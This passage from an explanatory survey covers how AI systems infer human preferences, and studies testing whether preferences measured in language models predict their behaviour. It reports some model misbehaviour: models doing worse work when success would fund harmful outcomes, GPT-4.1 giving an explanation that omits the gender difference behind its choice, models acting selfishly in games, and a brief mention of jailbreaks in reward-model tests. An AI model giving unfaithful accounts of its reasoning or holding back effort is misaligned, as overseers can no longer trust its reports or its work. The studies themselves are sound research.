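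The mistake affects her next trip. If the site offers the same two-stop flight and a direct one for $350, the assistant expects her to value avoiding two stops at only about $12, so it books the cheaper flight. With even odds, it would have expected $100 and booked the direct one. More data of the same kind would make the mistake worse, since a second choice misread in the same way would raise the 94 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

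### Which mistakes about the menu do harm

Freedman and colleagues call this choice-set misspecification, a learner's mistaken belief about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and she never notices the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

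They sort these mistakes by whether the person's menu included the option that is best for her, and by whether the learner's version of the menu is too small, too large or partly different. They leave out cases where the person picks an option missing from the learner's version, because that choice would reveal the mistake. To compare the rest, they simulated a robot learning how to cross four grids containing lava, with six pairs of menus per grid for each type of mistake. Regret is the reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong menu instead of the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

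| Best option | Learner's menu | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On the person's menu | Too small | 0.04 |
| On the person's menu | Too large | −0.04 |
| On the person's menu | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Missing from the person's menu | Too large | 0.228 |
| Missing from the person's menu | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so many of the mistakes didn't change how well the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from 24 runs, and the worst run accounts for half of it.

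The first two rows cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a person would choose the same thing from either of two menus and the learner is as likely to mistake the first menu for the second as the second for the first. The two mistakes have exactly opposite effects, so the average regret is zero. The proof depends on that symmetry, which real learners may not have. A learner that assumes people notice everything on the page always errs in the same direction, so its mistakes don't cancel.

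The assistant assumed the traveller had more flights to choose from than she did. If she doesn't mind stops, the flight she took was still the best one, and the mistake only made the assistant more confident of something true. If she does mind them, the best flight wasn't among her options, and the mistake misled the assistant about her preferences. The assistant can't tell whether its mistake was harmless without already knowing whether she minds stops.

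The inference goes most wrong when the person's choice looks like the worst of her options. Suppose the assistant thinks that her only alternative was a direct flight for $250, and adds a third possibility, that she enjoys stops and would pay $100 for each. If it starts with equal probabilities for all three, it ends up assigning a 78 per cent probability to her enjoying stops. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large menu, which makes this kind of reversal less likely, and checking with the person when a choice looks odd. Assuming a large menu caused the original error about the traveller, but asking her about the direct flight would have corrected it.

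We can also assume less about what a person considered. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) discusses an economic model in which the observer knows only the smallest number of options a person might have considered. If the site lists three flights and the traveller considered at least two, the one she took can't be her least favourite of the three. We can infer that she wouldn't pay more than $600 to avoid a stop, but little more, since $0 and $100 are both still possible.

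The learner may also be wrong about how people choose. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, but in its experiments the reward error shrank consistently as the model improved. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to describe exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises this line of work as showing that the exponential model tolerates quite a range of errors, while a model in which people always choose the best option tolerates none.

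People can also be mistaken about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who want a robot to reach the same place, but one wrongly believes the robot can move through walls. They judge short stretches of its movement differently because they expect different things to happen next. A learner that accounts for these expectations recovers the same goal from both people's answers.

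### Reward functions that fit equally well

Now suppose the assistant knows every menu exactly, but all the traveller's choices come from the page that hides connections. Let her reward for a flight be minus its price, minus *k* pounds per stop. No flight on the page has a stop, so every value of *k* fits her bookings equally well.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether such an ambiguity matters. The data are good enough if all the reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead the system to do the same thing in its job. The data pass this test while the assistant books from the filtered page, because it buys the same ticket whatever the value of *k*. Once someone removes the filter, the data fail the test, because the assistant buys the £60 flight with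 the eleven-hour layover if *k* is 0 and the £90 nonstop flight if *k* is 100.

Some ambiguities survive a change of environment. Suppose we adjust a reward function so that the traveller gains 50 points whenever she lands at a stopover and loses them when she leaves. Every completed journey has the same total as before, so the best route stays the same. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a broad class of such adjustments never changes the best behaviour. But the adjustment has to be zero wherever a journey can end. If a strike leaves her stuck at the stopover, she keeps the 50 points, so that outcome scores higher than it did under the original reward function.

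People's choices in a training environment don't constrain the rewards inferred for events that cannot happen there. The obvious remedy is to watch people somewhere those events can happen. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, observing experts in environments that work differently identifies the reward function up to a constant. It also has the learner choose the environments. The assistant could do this simply by turning off the filter and seeing what the traveller books. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides one framework for both this kind of ambiguity about rewards and errors in the model of the person.

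### When someone writes the reward down

The traveller might lose patience with the assistant's guesses and tell it to book the cheapest flight. But she has only seen nonstop flights, so it isn't clear that she wants the rule to apply to a page that includes connecting flights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a reward function as evidence of what its writer wants, given the circumstances they had in mind when they wrote it.

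In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice probably wrote a reward function that works well, by her true standard, in the environment she was picturing. The probability that she writes a given reward function is again proportional to exp(*β* × the true reward of the behaviour it produces in that environment). Since that environment had no lava, a true reward function that penalises lava explains what she wrote just as well as one that ignores it, so the robot learns nothing about lava from what she wrote.

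The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut over lava gains 3 points, and the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance that crossing lava loses 10. The shortcut gains 1 point on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and score each square by the lowest reward that any of them gave it. They trained it on simulated maps of dirt and grass and tested it on maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. It reliably avoided the lava when it could recognise each type of ground, and did nearly as well with only raw sensor readings. It did much worse when software had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Alice's reward function was then no longer a weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made it harder for the robot to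 infer what else she might have wanted.

A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. If it judges by the worst case, its behaviour also depends on which outcome counts as zero, which wouldn't matter if it were maximizing an average. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the learner must also know the set of reward functions from which the designer was choosing, but Alice might have written a function outside that set if she had thought of it.

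Later work has mostly tried to show the designer more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write a reward function for each of several environments and treats each one as separate evidence of what she wants. In a 2021 method by He and Dragan, the learner searches for an unusual environment where the stated reward fails, so that the designer can revise the reward. The assistant could do the same by showing the traveller the eleven-hour layover and asking whether "cheapest" was supposed to include it.

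### When the learner ignores the context

The methods described so far assume a single person with a single reward function, but chatbot developers pool comparisons from many people, often without recording who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the learner's data, such as who is answering, the day of the week or what people were told to look for.

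They prove that if a learner fits one reward function to such data with the two-option formula, and the data cover all pairs equally, it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 100 people compare three answers to a question: a short one, a long one, and a clumsily worded copy of the long one. Sixty want a short answer.

| | Value to 60 people | Value to 40 people | Average value | Comparisons won |
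|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Long answer | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Clumsy copy | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The short answer has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. Yet the learner gives the long answer the highest reward, because everybody prefers it to the clumsy copy. Without the copy, the short answer would win. The copy works like the decoy pen in Simonson and Tversky's experiment, except that it hasn't changed anybody's preferences. The effect comes entirely from how the learner combines the votes. The 60 people who prefer the short answer could make it win by falsely saying that they prefer the clumsy copy to the long answer.

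Even with only two options, the learner can pick the wrong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose essay tips are worth 10 to everyone, while information about grants is worth 9 to the 80 per cent who are well off and 100 to the rest. The grant information is worth more on average, at 27.2, but loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with essay tips.

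A better way of fitting the comparisons would not solve this. If the poorer students valued the information at 11 instead of 100, they would give the same answers, but the information's average value would be 9.4 and the tips really would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages. They also show that if hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every option, the learner normally gets the order right.

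Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward function fitted to both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A version that learned ranges and used the bottom of each answer's range as its score did so for 13.4 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Learning the ranges wasn't enough by itself, since the version scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1 per cent of jailbreaks when it didn't use the bottom of the range.

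These tests scored reward functions, not chatbots trained with them. The same caution also wouldn't help the poorer students. The grant information may be worth as little as 9 to someone, while the tips are worth 10 to everyone, so a cautious learner would still choose the tips.

### Timing the choice

The comparisons fail because they don't show how strongly anyone feels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) infers the strength of people's preferences from how long they take to answer. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's leaning wanders at random but drifts towards the option she prefers. The speed of the drift, *v*, is the difference in utility between the options. She chooses when her leaning reaches a boundary at distance *b* on either side.

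The chance that she takes the better option is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*bv*)), which is the two-option formula again. Her choice probabilities therefore depend only on the product of *b* and *v*, so a cautious person with a weak preference can have the same ones as a hasty person with a strong preference. Their average decision times, (*b*/*v*) × tanh(*bv*), would differ. With *b* at 1, the average is 0.92 units of time for a drift of 0.5 and 0.33 for a drift of 3.

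Suppose that 80 per cent of students lean towards essay tips with a drift of 0.5, and 20 per cent towards grant information with a drift of 3. The average drift is then 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 towards the grants. But about 59 per cent of choices go to the tips, so a learner that uses only choices gets the direction wrong. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of the time it took, which gives quick answers more influence. They prove that their estimate approaches the true average as the number of students grows, even if each student answers only once and *b* is unknown.

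The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are more careful than others, the method will wrongly treat their slowness as indifference. The evidence from real people is also modest. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. On a scale where 1 means an estimate gives money and delay the right relative weight, estimates from choices alone scored about 0.993, and adding response times raised this to 0.998. Reading two long chatbot answers takes much longer than comparing two sums of money, so response times for chatbot answers might mostly reflect how fast people read. The standard datasets for training chatbots also don't record response times.

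Two earlier papers, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025), use response times mainly to learn from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) aims to have a model infer a new person's reward function from a few examples of her choices, without retraining, and makes the stronger claim that this is "fundamentally impossible" from choices alone. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network that must turn a summary of her choices into a reward function by a fixed linear rule. It doesn't show that the choices lack the necessary information, because if they follow the two-option formula, enough of them from varied pairs will determine how much weight she gives each feature.

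Their experiments suggest that response times help in practice. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on simulated choices. Its accuracy in predicting the choices of people unlike those in its training data rose from 69 to 88 per cent when it also had their response times. With 16 examples from real people choosing between snacks, accuracy on new people rose from 63 to 71 per cent.

### Learning what the context does

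A learner can ask about the effects of context instead of trying to undo them. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) starts with a kitchen robot whose owner wants it to keep away from the stove when the stove is hot but doesn't care when it is cold. A learner that treats these as two tasks has to start again for each one, although the owner puts safety before speed in both. The distance to the stove just matters more for safety when the stove is hot.

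Their method learns the two things separately. It first shows the owner pairs of situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from the stove. It learns from the answers to treat all distances alike when the stove is off. It then asks ordinary questions about which situation she prefers, to learn how she trades one feature against another. In simulations, the method reached the same accuracy as competing methods with a tenth as many ordinary questions, and was up to 15 per cent better when it could ask only five to ten.

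That comparison leaves out the 100 or 300 preparatory questions that both sides also received. In the tests with 100, only one feature depended on context, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used every preparatory question on it. The lead was smaller when all three features depended on context. Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences and rated the result above a version that ignored context, with little improvement after 50 questions. Six of them roughly agreed on how far a robot holding a sharp utensil should stay from a person, while the other six held five different views.

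The traveller might suit this method. Suppose she always puts punctuality before money, and a connection matters a lot before a meeting but hardly at all before a holiday. The assistant could ask about connections once and use the answer for every later trip, but it would need to know that the purpose of the trip was worth asking about. The method can identify which recorded circumstances affect a feature, but someone has to supply the features in a form people can understand. It also assumes that the underlying preference stays the same, which would be false for somebody who cares less about punctuality on holiday.

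Two other projects build context into the model of choice. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) predicts how a whole population's preferences shift with circumstances. Its example is a ride-hailing company whose drivers ignore the recommended route. The company can use the predictions to assign drivers so that their arrival times are predictable. In simulations, the squared difference between expected and actual costs was 1.6 to 25 times smaller than with the best rival methods.

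*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) models judgements about who should receive scarce humanitarian aid. Nowak cites the Borda result as a reason not to fit one reward function to many cultures, since the average might be a rule that none of them holds. His model instead mixes eight sets of weights based on information about each participant. It recovered the order of importance that he had built into 5.6 million simulated sessions, but he has not trained it on real data. Hudson and colleagues also tested their method only on simulated drivers. Both methods can find the effects of context when the designers put those effects into the data and record everything that causes them, but neither has yet been tested with a cause that was left unrecorded.

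### Asking a language model what she would pay

An assistant could skip most of this by giving a language model a description of the traveller and asking how much she would pay for each flight. Several recent systems turn such answers into a utility function and then choose the option that scores highest. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether any utility function fits the answers. This tests whether a model's estimates about a person agree with each other, not whether the model has preferences of its own.

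Ford and colleagues asked for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $500 for a direct flight and up to $420 for one with a stop. The direct flight costs $400 and the other $350, so she would gain $100 from the first and $70 from the second. If someone then asks the model how much the price of the second flight would have to change to make her indifferent between the two, the answer should be a $30 reduction.

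They put 300 questions of these kinds, about flights, flats and hotel rooms, to six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They then gave each flight, flat and room the value that best fit a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and flats and 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms, depending on the model. All six models' answers were more inconsistent than chance could explain.

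Most of the inconsistency was between the two ways of asking. Depending on the model, direct comparisons differed significantly from those implied by separate valuations in 42 to 88 per cent of cases. In one to six of 48 comparisons, the two methods clearly favoured different purchases, so the assistant's booking would have depended on how its programmers had phrased the question.

People can be inconsistent in the same way, as Hsee's experiment with music dictionaries showed. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so they can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the people the models stand in for. Their test also assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

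They recommend checking a model's estimates against the judgements of real people where possible. Even consistent answers need this check, because a model could give the same figure for both ways of asking and still be wrong about what the traveller would pay. When the two ways of asking favour different flights, the disagreement at least shows which flights the assistant should ask her about.

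## Whether preferences measured in language models predict what they do

Suppose the language model behind the traveller's assistant always names the same airline when asked which of two deserves more business. The company that sells the assistant would want to know whether the model also searches harder for that airline's flights or shows the preference only when asked that question.

### Fitting a ranking to paired choices

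The method that most researchers use to measure such preferences comes from a 2025 paper on "utility engineering" by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. An experimenter shows a model two outcomes, asks which it prefers, and repeats this for thousands of pairs. A formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone then turns the answers into scores. It treats the value of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so the probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is

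*P*(*i* over *j*) = Φ((*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ) ÷ √(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. If the square root equals 1, an outcome whose mean is higher by 1 wins 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and deviations that best fit the answers, and the means are the model's fitted utilities.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of this kind to seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Three of the four sets of outcomes involved saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth was a list of 136 political policies. They asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would show no preference.

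In each domain, 5 per cent of the pairs were set aside to test a ranking fitted to other pairs. The ranking predicted the answers correctly 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and domain, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that answered haphazardly, or whose choices were mostly circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), could not have produced this result. The rankings also include preferences that no developer is likely to have intended, such as five of the seven models putting saving one person from Russia among their three lowest outcomes for countries.

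But the accuracy figure is weaker evidence about such preferences than it seems. In three of the domains, the outcomes differ in how many lives they save, and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. A ranking based almost entirely on the numbers would therefore predict the choice in many of the pairs. Accuracy was highest, at 98.6 per cent, for religions, where all seven models ranked saving 1,000 people at the top and saving one at the bottom. It was lowest for policies, which have no numbers, but was still 92.1 per cent.

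The pairs that Zhou and Ackerman set aside were also the same kind of question as the others, so predicting them doesn't show whether the scores predict choices in other kinds of question. And the scores don't measure how much an outcome matters, because the gap between two scores depends on how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other. If a model always picked saving 60 pandas over saving 59, their scores would be far apart, even if the difference had no effect on anything else the model did.

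### Offering the preferred outcome as a reward

If a model's ranking motivates it, the model should do better work when success brings about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman asked the seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome each was written for.

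Across 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of those that didn't end in a tie. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half the comparisons were ties, which is what one would expect if the reward made no difference, but also if the judges couldn't tell good work from slightly better work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the same tasks with other changes to the prompt:

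| First prompt compared with second | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or one ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make a great effort, or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task, or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Success funds something harmful, or nothing | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that the judges could detect improvement and makes it unlikely that the models were already doing their best for every outcome. When Zhou and Ackerman compared work for preferred outcomes with the same ordinary work that urging had improved on, the work for preferred outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time.

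Zhou and Ackerman considered two further explanations. One was that the outcomes were too similar in value. If so, pairs with a larger gap in fitted utility should have shown more of an effect, but there was no reliable trend. This check is weaker than it looks, since the gaps measure how consistently the models chose one outcome over the other, which may have little to do with how strongly they were motivated. The other explanation was that the models needed time to think about the reward. Turning on their reasoning made no difference, but this was tested only with essays.

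The models might also have doubted that a sponsor would pay, and Zhou and Ackerman did not ask them whether they believed it. The prompts told the models to focus solely on the task, which may have discouraged them from considering the reward. Neither explanation fits easily with the results for harmful outcomes, where the prompts gave similar instructions but the models did worse work. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and they removed outright refusals before judging the work. A model may do poor work in these cases because its training taught it to hold back from such requests, however likely the sponsor is to pay. If so, the result shows that some stated consequences affect a model's work, but not that the rest of its ranking does.

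Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the method doesn't find "desires" like those that motivate animals, and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks, although they tested none of the most capable models because of the cost. The second is riskier. In a 2026 study they cite, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice is much closer to choosing between two outcomes than writing an essay is. The traveller's assistant might therefore recommend the airline it ranks higher without searching any harder for its flights, and the recommendation alone could cost her money. A ranking of nationalities would matter similarly if a government asked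 a model to help decide which country should receive a shipment of medicine.

### Stated principles and particular cases

A preference can also fail to carry over from one choice to another. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with what they choose in particular cases. GPT-4.1, for instance, answered yes when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Given a case in which an autonomous car was about to hit five pedestrians, the model chose to swerve if that would hit one other person, but not if it would hit two.

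Researchers asked language models 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and morality. For each question, they measured how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases, and how often its choices in particular cases followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because Claude gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, which left few stated principles to compare.

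These averages include some differences that are not contradictions. Somebody can accept sacrificing one person for five and still hesitate to sacrifice two. Another question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the cases that followed, the model had to choose as "Peter" or "Kate". A model could answer without contradiction that people in general care more about looks and that Kate doesn't.

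The answers about Peter and Kate show why asking a model for its reasons isn't enough. Both had the same income, were equally good-looking and had similar pairs of partners to choose from. GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate. When Gu and colleagues asked it to explain Kate's choice, its explanation cited compatibility and financial stability but didn't mention that she was a woman, the only thing that had changed from Peter's case.

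### Choice tests and games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison by fitting one utility function to two kinds of choice. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B a set of 15 choice tests, most of them adapted from tests that economists and psychologists use with people. Typical tests ask for a division of money between oneself and someone else, or between oneself and an environmental cause. The same models also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt described. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the utility function was

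*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*.

*X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much payoffs, inequality and the environment matter, and *a* is the partner's share of the weight on payoffs. When *a* = 0, the partner's payoff gets none of that weight, and when *a* = ½, both payoffs get equal weight.

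All three models came out close to *a* = ½ in the tests but close to zero in all three games. For example, in one game each player starts a round with ten tokens and can contribute some or all of them. If a contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner, and we ignore inequality and the environment, a player with *a* = ½ values keeping a token at ½ × 1 = 0.5 and contributing it at ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.7, and so contributes everything. A player with *a* = 0 values keeping the token at 1 and contributing it at 0.6, and so contributes nothing. In this game, Muse and Qwen got high payoffs and their partners got low ones, whereas the models' test answers predicted a much more even split.

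A player can also look selfish because it plans badly. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated how each model planned along with its preferences, allowing for the possibility that it discounted future rewards, looked only one round ahead, repeated earlier moves or chose at random. They also compared the predictions with the models' choices in just the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The models still took more for themselves than the tests had predicted.

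Abels and colleagues told the language models to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment or only about the partner's payoff. For most of the preference weights, estimates from one game were closer to those from another game than estimates from the choice tests were. A model of behaviour fitted to one game usually predicted moves in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the language model followed its instructions perfectly.

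That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the games, which share the same format, kinds of payoff and sort of partner. Some of the agreement also comes from the instructions, since a model told to be generous will look more generous in every game if it follows them at all. Even the instructed priorities didn't always carry over. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Their average weight was 0.95 in the choice tests and 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using a shared resource.

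All three studies found that a model's answers to one kind of question can be consistent with each other and still predict its behaviour elsewhere poorly, but they interpret this differently. Zhou and Ackerman doubt that the measured preferences motivate anything, while Gu and colleagues think that a model has several competing principles and that the context determines which one it applies. Abels and colleagues treat the models as having preferences that games reveal better than tests do. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Zhou and Ackerman measured how well a model did a task when the reward was unrelated to the task's content. In the games, the task was about the payoffs themselves, and the model only had to choose a move.

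The word "game" may have affected the models, since it suggests that players should try to win. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so they can't rule this out.

### How much the wording matters

Wording alone can change most of a model's answers. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a problem in which everyone alive must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive whatever happens, and those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. Wang and Zhang began the first version of the prompt by saying that anyone who chooses A will survive. In the second, they said that those who choose B will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. The rules are the same except in an exact tie, which the second version doesn't cover.

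The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first version and 68.8 per cent with the second. Claude models refused to answer in about a quarter of the trials, but otherwise always chose A in the first version and B in the second. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The share of B choices rose from 9 to 71 per cent for GPT models and from 0 to 38 per cent for Gemini models. Only the three DeepSeek models showed no significant change, going from 25 to 35 per cent.

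Neither answer is a mistake, because the better choice depends on what one expects other people to do and how much one cares about them. But the second version never states that A is safe, so some of the effect may come from a model's failure to infer it. In trials where the model showed its reasoning, it chose B 0.3 per cent of the time in the first version and 25 per cent in the second, compared with 5 and 81 per cent in the other trials. The trials with and without reasoning may have come from different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning made the effect smaller.

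Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used problems like Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic. Each offered a safe option that was certain to save a third of what was at risk, and a gamble that would save all of it or none. The models chose the safe option much less often when the text described losses. Before choosing, they could also read up to four of seven cards with more details about the options. The table gives the fall in safe choices under loss wording, in percentage points:

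| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Among people, the corresponding gap in Tversky and Kahneman's study was 50 points. Reading more cards usually narrowed the gap, but GPT-4o-mini's was slightly wider with four cards than with none. The narrowing in other models is hard to interpret because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. A model that had gambled under loss wording would have had new reasons to choose the safe option, even if it was as sensitive to the wording as before. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the problems without changing the facts or the gain or loss wording, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

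*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared models that answer directly with models trained to reason first. It gave 20 models choices between gambles, described either as gains or as losses. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were largely insensitive to the wording and to the order of the options, and mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered directly, were sensitive to both wording and order. Pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training showed the same contrast, which suggests that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of it.

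Wording may still influence a reasoning model when arithmetic doesn't settle the answer, as is the case for most questions about what someone prefers. When one gamble has a higher average payoff, a model that calculates the averages will get the same answer under either wording. But in two of Chandramouli and Gernand's four problems, the safe option and the gamble save the same number on average, so the calculation doesn't favour either. In Wang and Zhang's problem, a model would first have to guess how everyone else will choose.

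Ge and colleagues also found that reasoning models can choose differently when the stated odds are replaced with a list of past results. Most of the open models became much less likely to choose the higher average payoff, though the leading commercial ones changed less. All the models in these three studies are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

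### The limits of prediction from behaviour

An observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve, and has seen all its past choices and their results, may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict without knowing the agent's beliefs about what causes what.

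One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B so that as many patients as possible recover. It has correctly learned how often each treatment works. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. In that group, A works for everyone and B for half. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the system choose?

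It may seem obvious that it will choose A. But the past results show only how the treatments work for people whose blood pressure was healthy already. The other 60 per cent might respond differently once the drug has changed theirs, and nothing in the system's past behaviour shows what it believes about them. We can work out the limits:

- Treatment A will work for the original 40 per cent, and for anywhere between none and all of the other 60 per cent. The system could therefore expect a recovery rate between 40 and 100 per cent.
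- Treatment B will work for half of the original 40 per cent, which is 20 per cent of all patients, and again for none or all of the rest. The system could expect a rate between 20 and 80 per cent.

The system might therefore believe that A is anywhere from 40 points worse than B to 80 points better. Some beliefs that fit everything it has done would lead it to choose A and others B, so the observer can't tell which treatment it would choose.

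The limits tighten as the new setting becomes more like the old one. If 90 per cent of past patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates, the system would expect A to work for at least 90 per cent of patients and B for at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent, so it would have to choose A. But if fewer than half of past patients had healthy blood pressure, even a treatment that always worked for them could not be certain to beat one that never did, because the results would be unknown for more than half of patients.

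Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds for this kind of change are exact. When the bounds don't rule out an option, some set of beliefs always fits the agent's past behaviour and would lead it to take that option. Past behaviour is even less informative if the observer doesn't know what has changed. If the hospital tells the system only that its new patients have different blood pressure, without saying how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any option, however much of it the observer has seen.

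The example also assumes that the system knows the true success rates in the old setting and always chooses what it expects to work best, and that the observer knows it is aiming at recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that relaxing some of these assumptions widens the bounds. If the system's beliefs about the old setting may be slightly wrong, for example, it could consider A as much as 55 points worse, instead of 40. With language models, an observer usually knows much less. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, a model that expected no sponsor to pay would have made the same paired choices as one that expected payment, but it would have had no reason to write a better essay, whatever it ranked highest.

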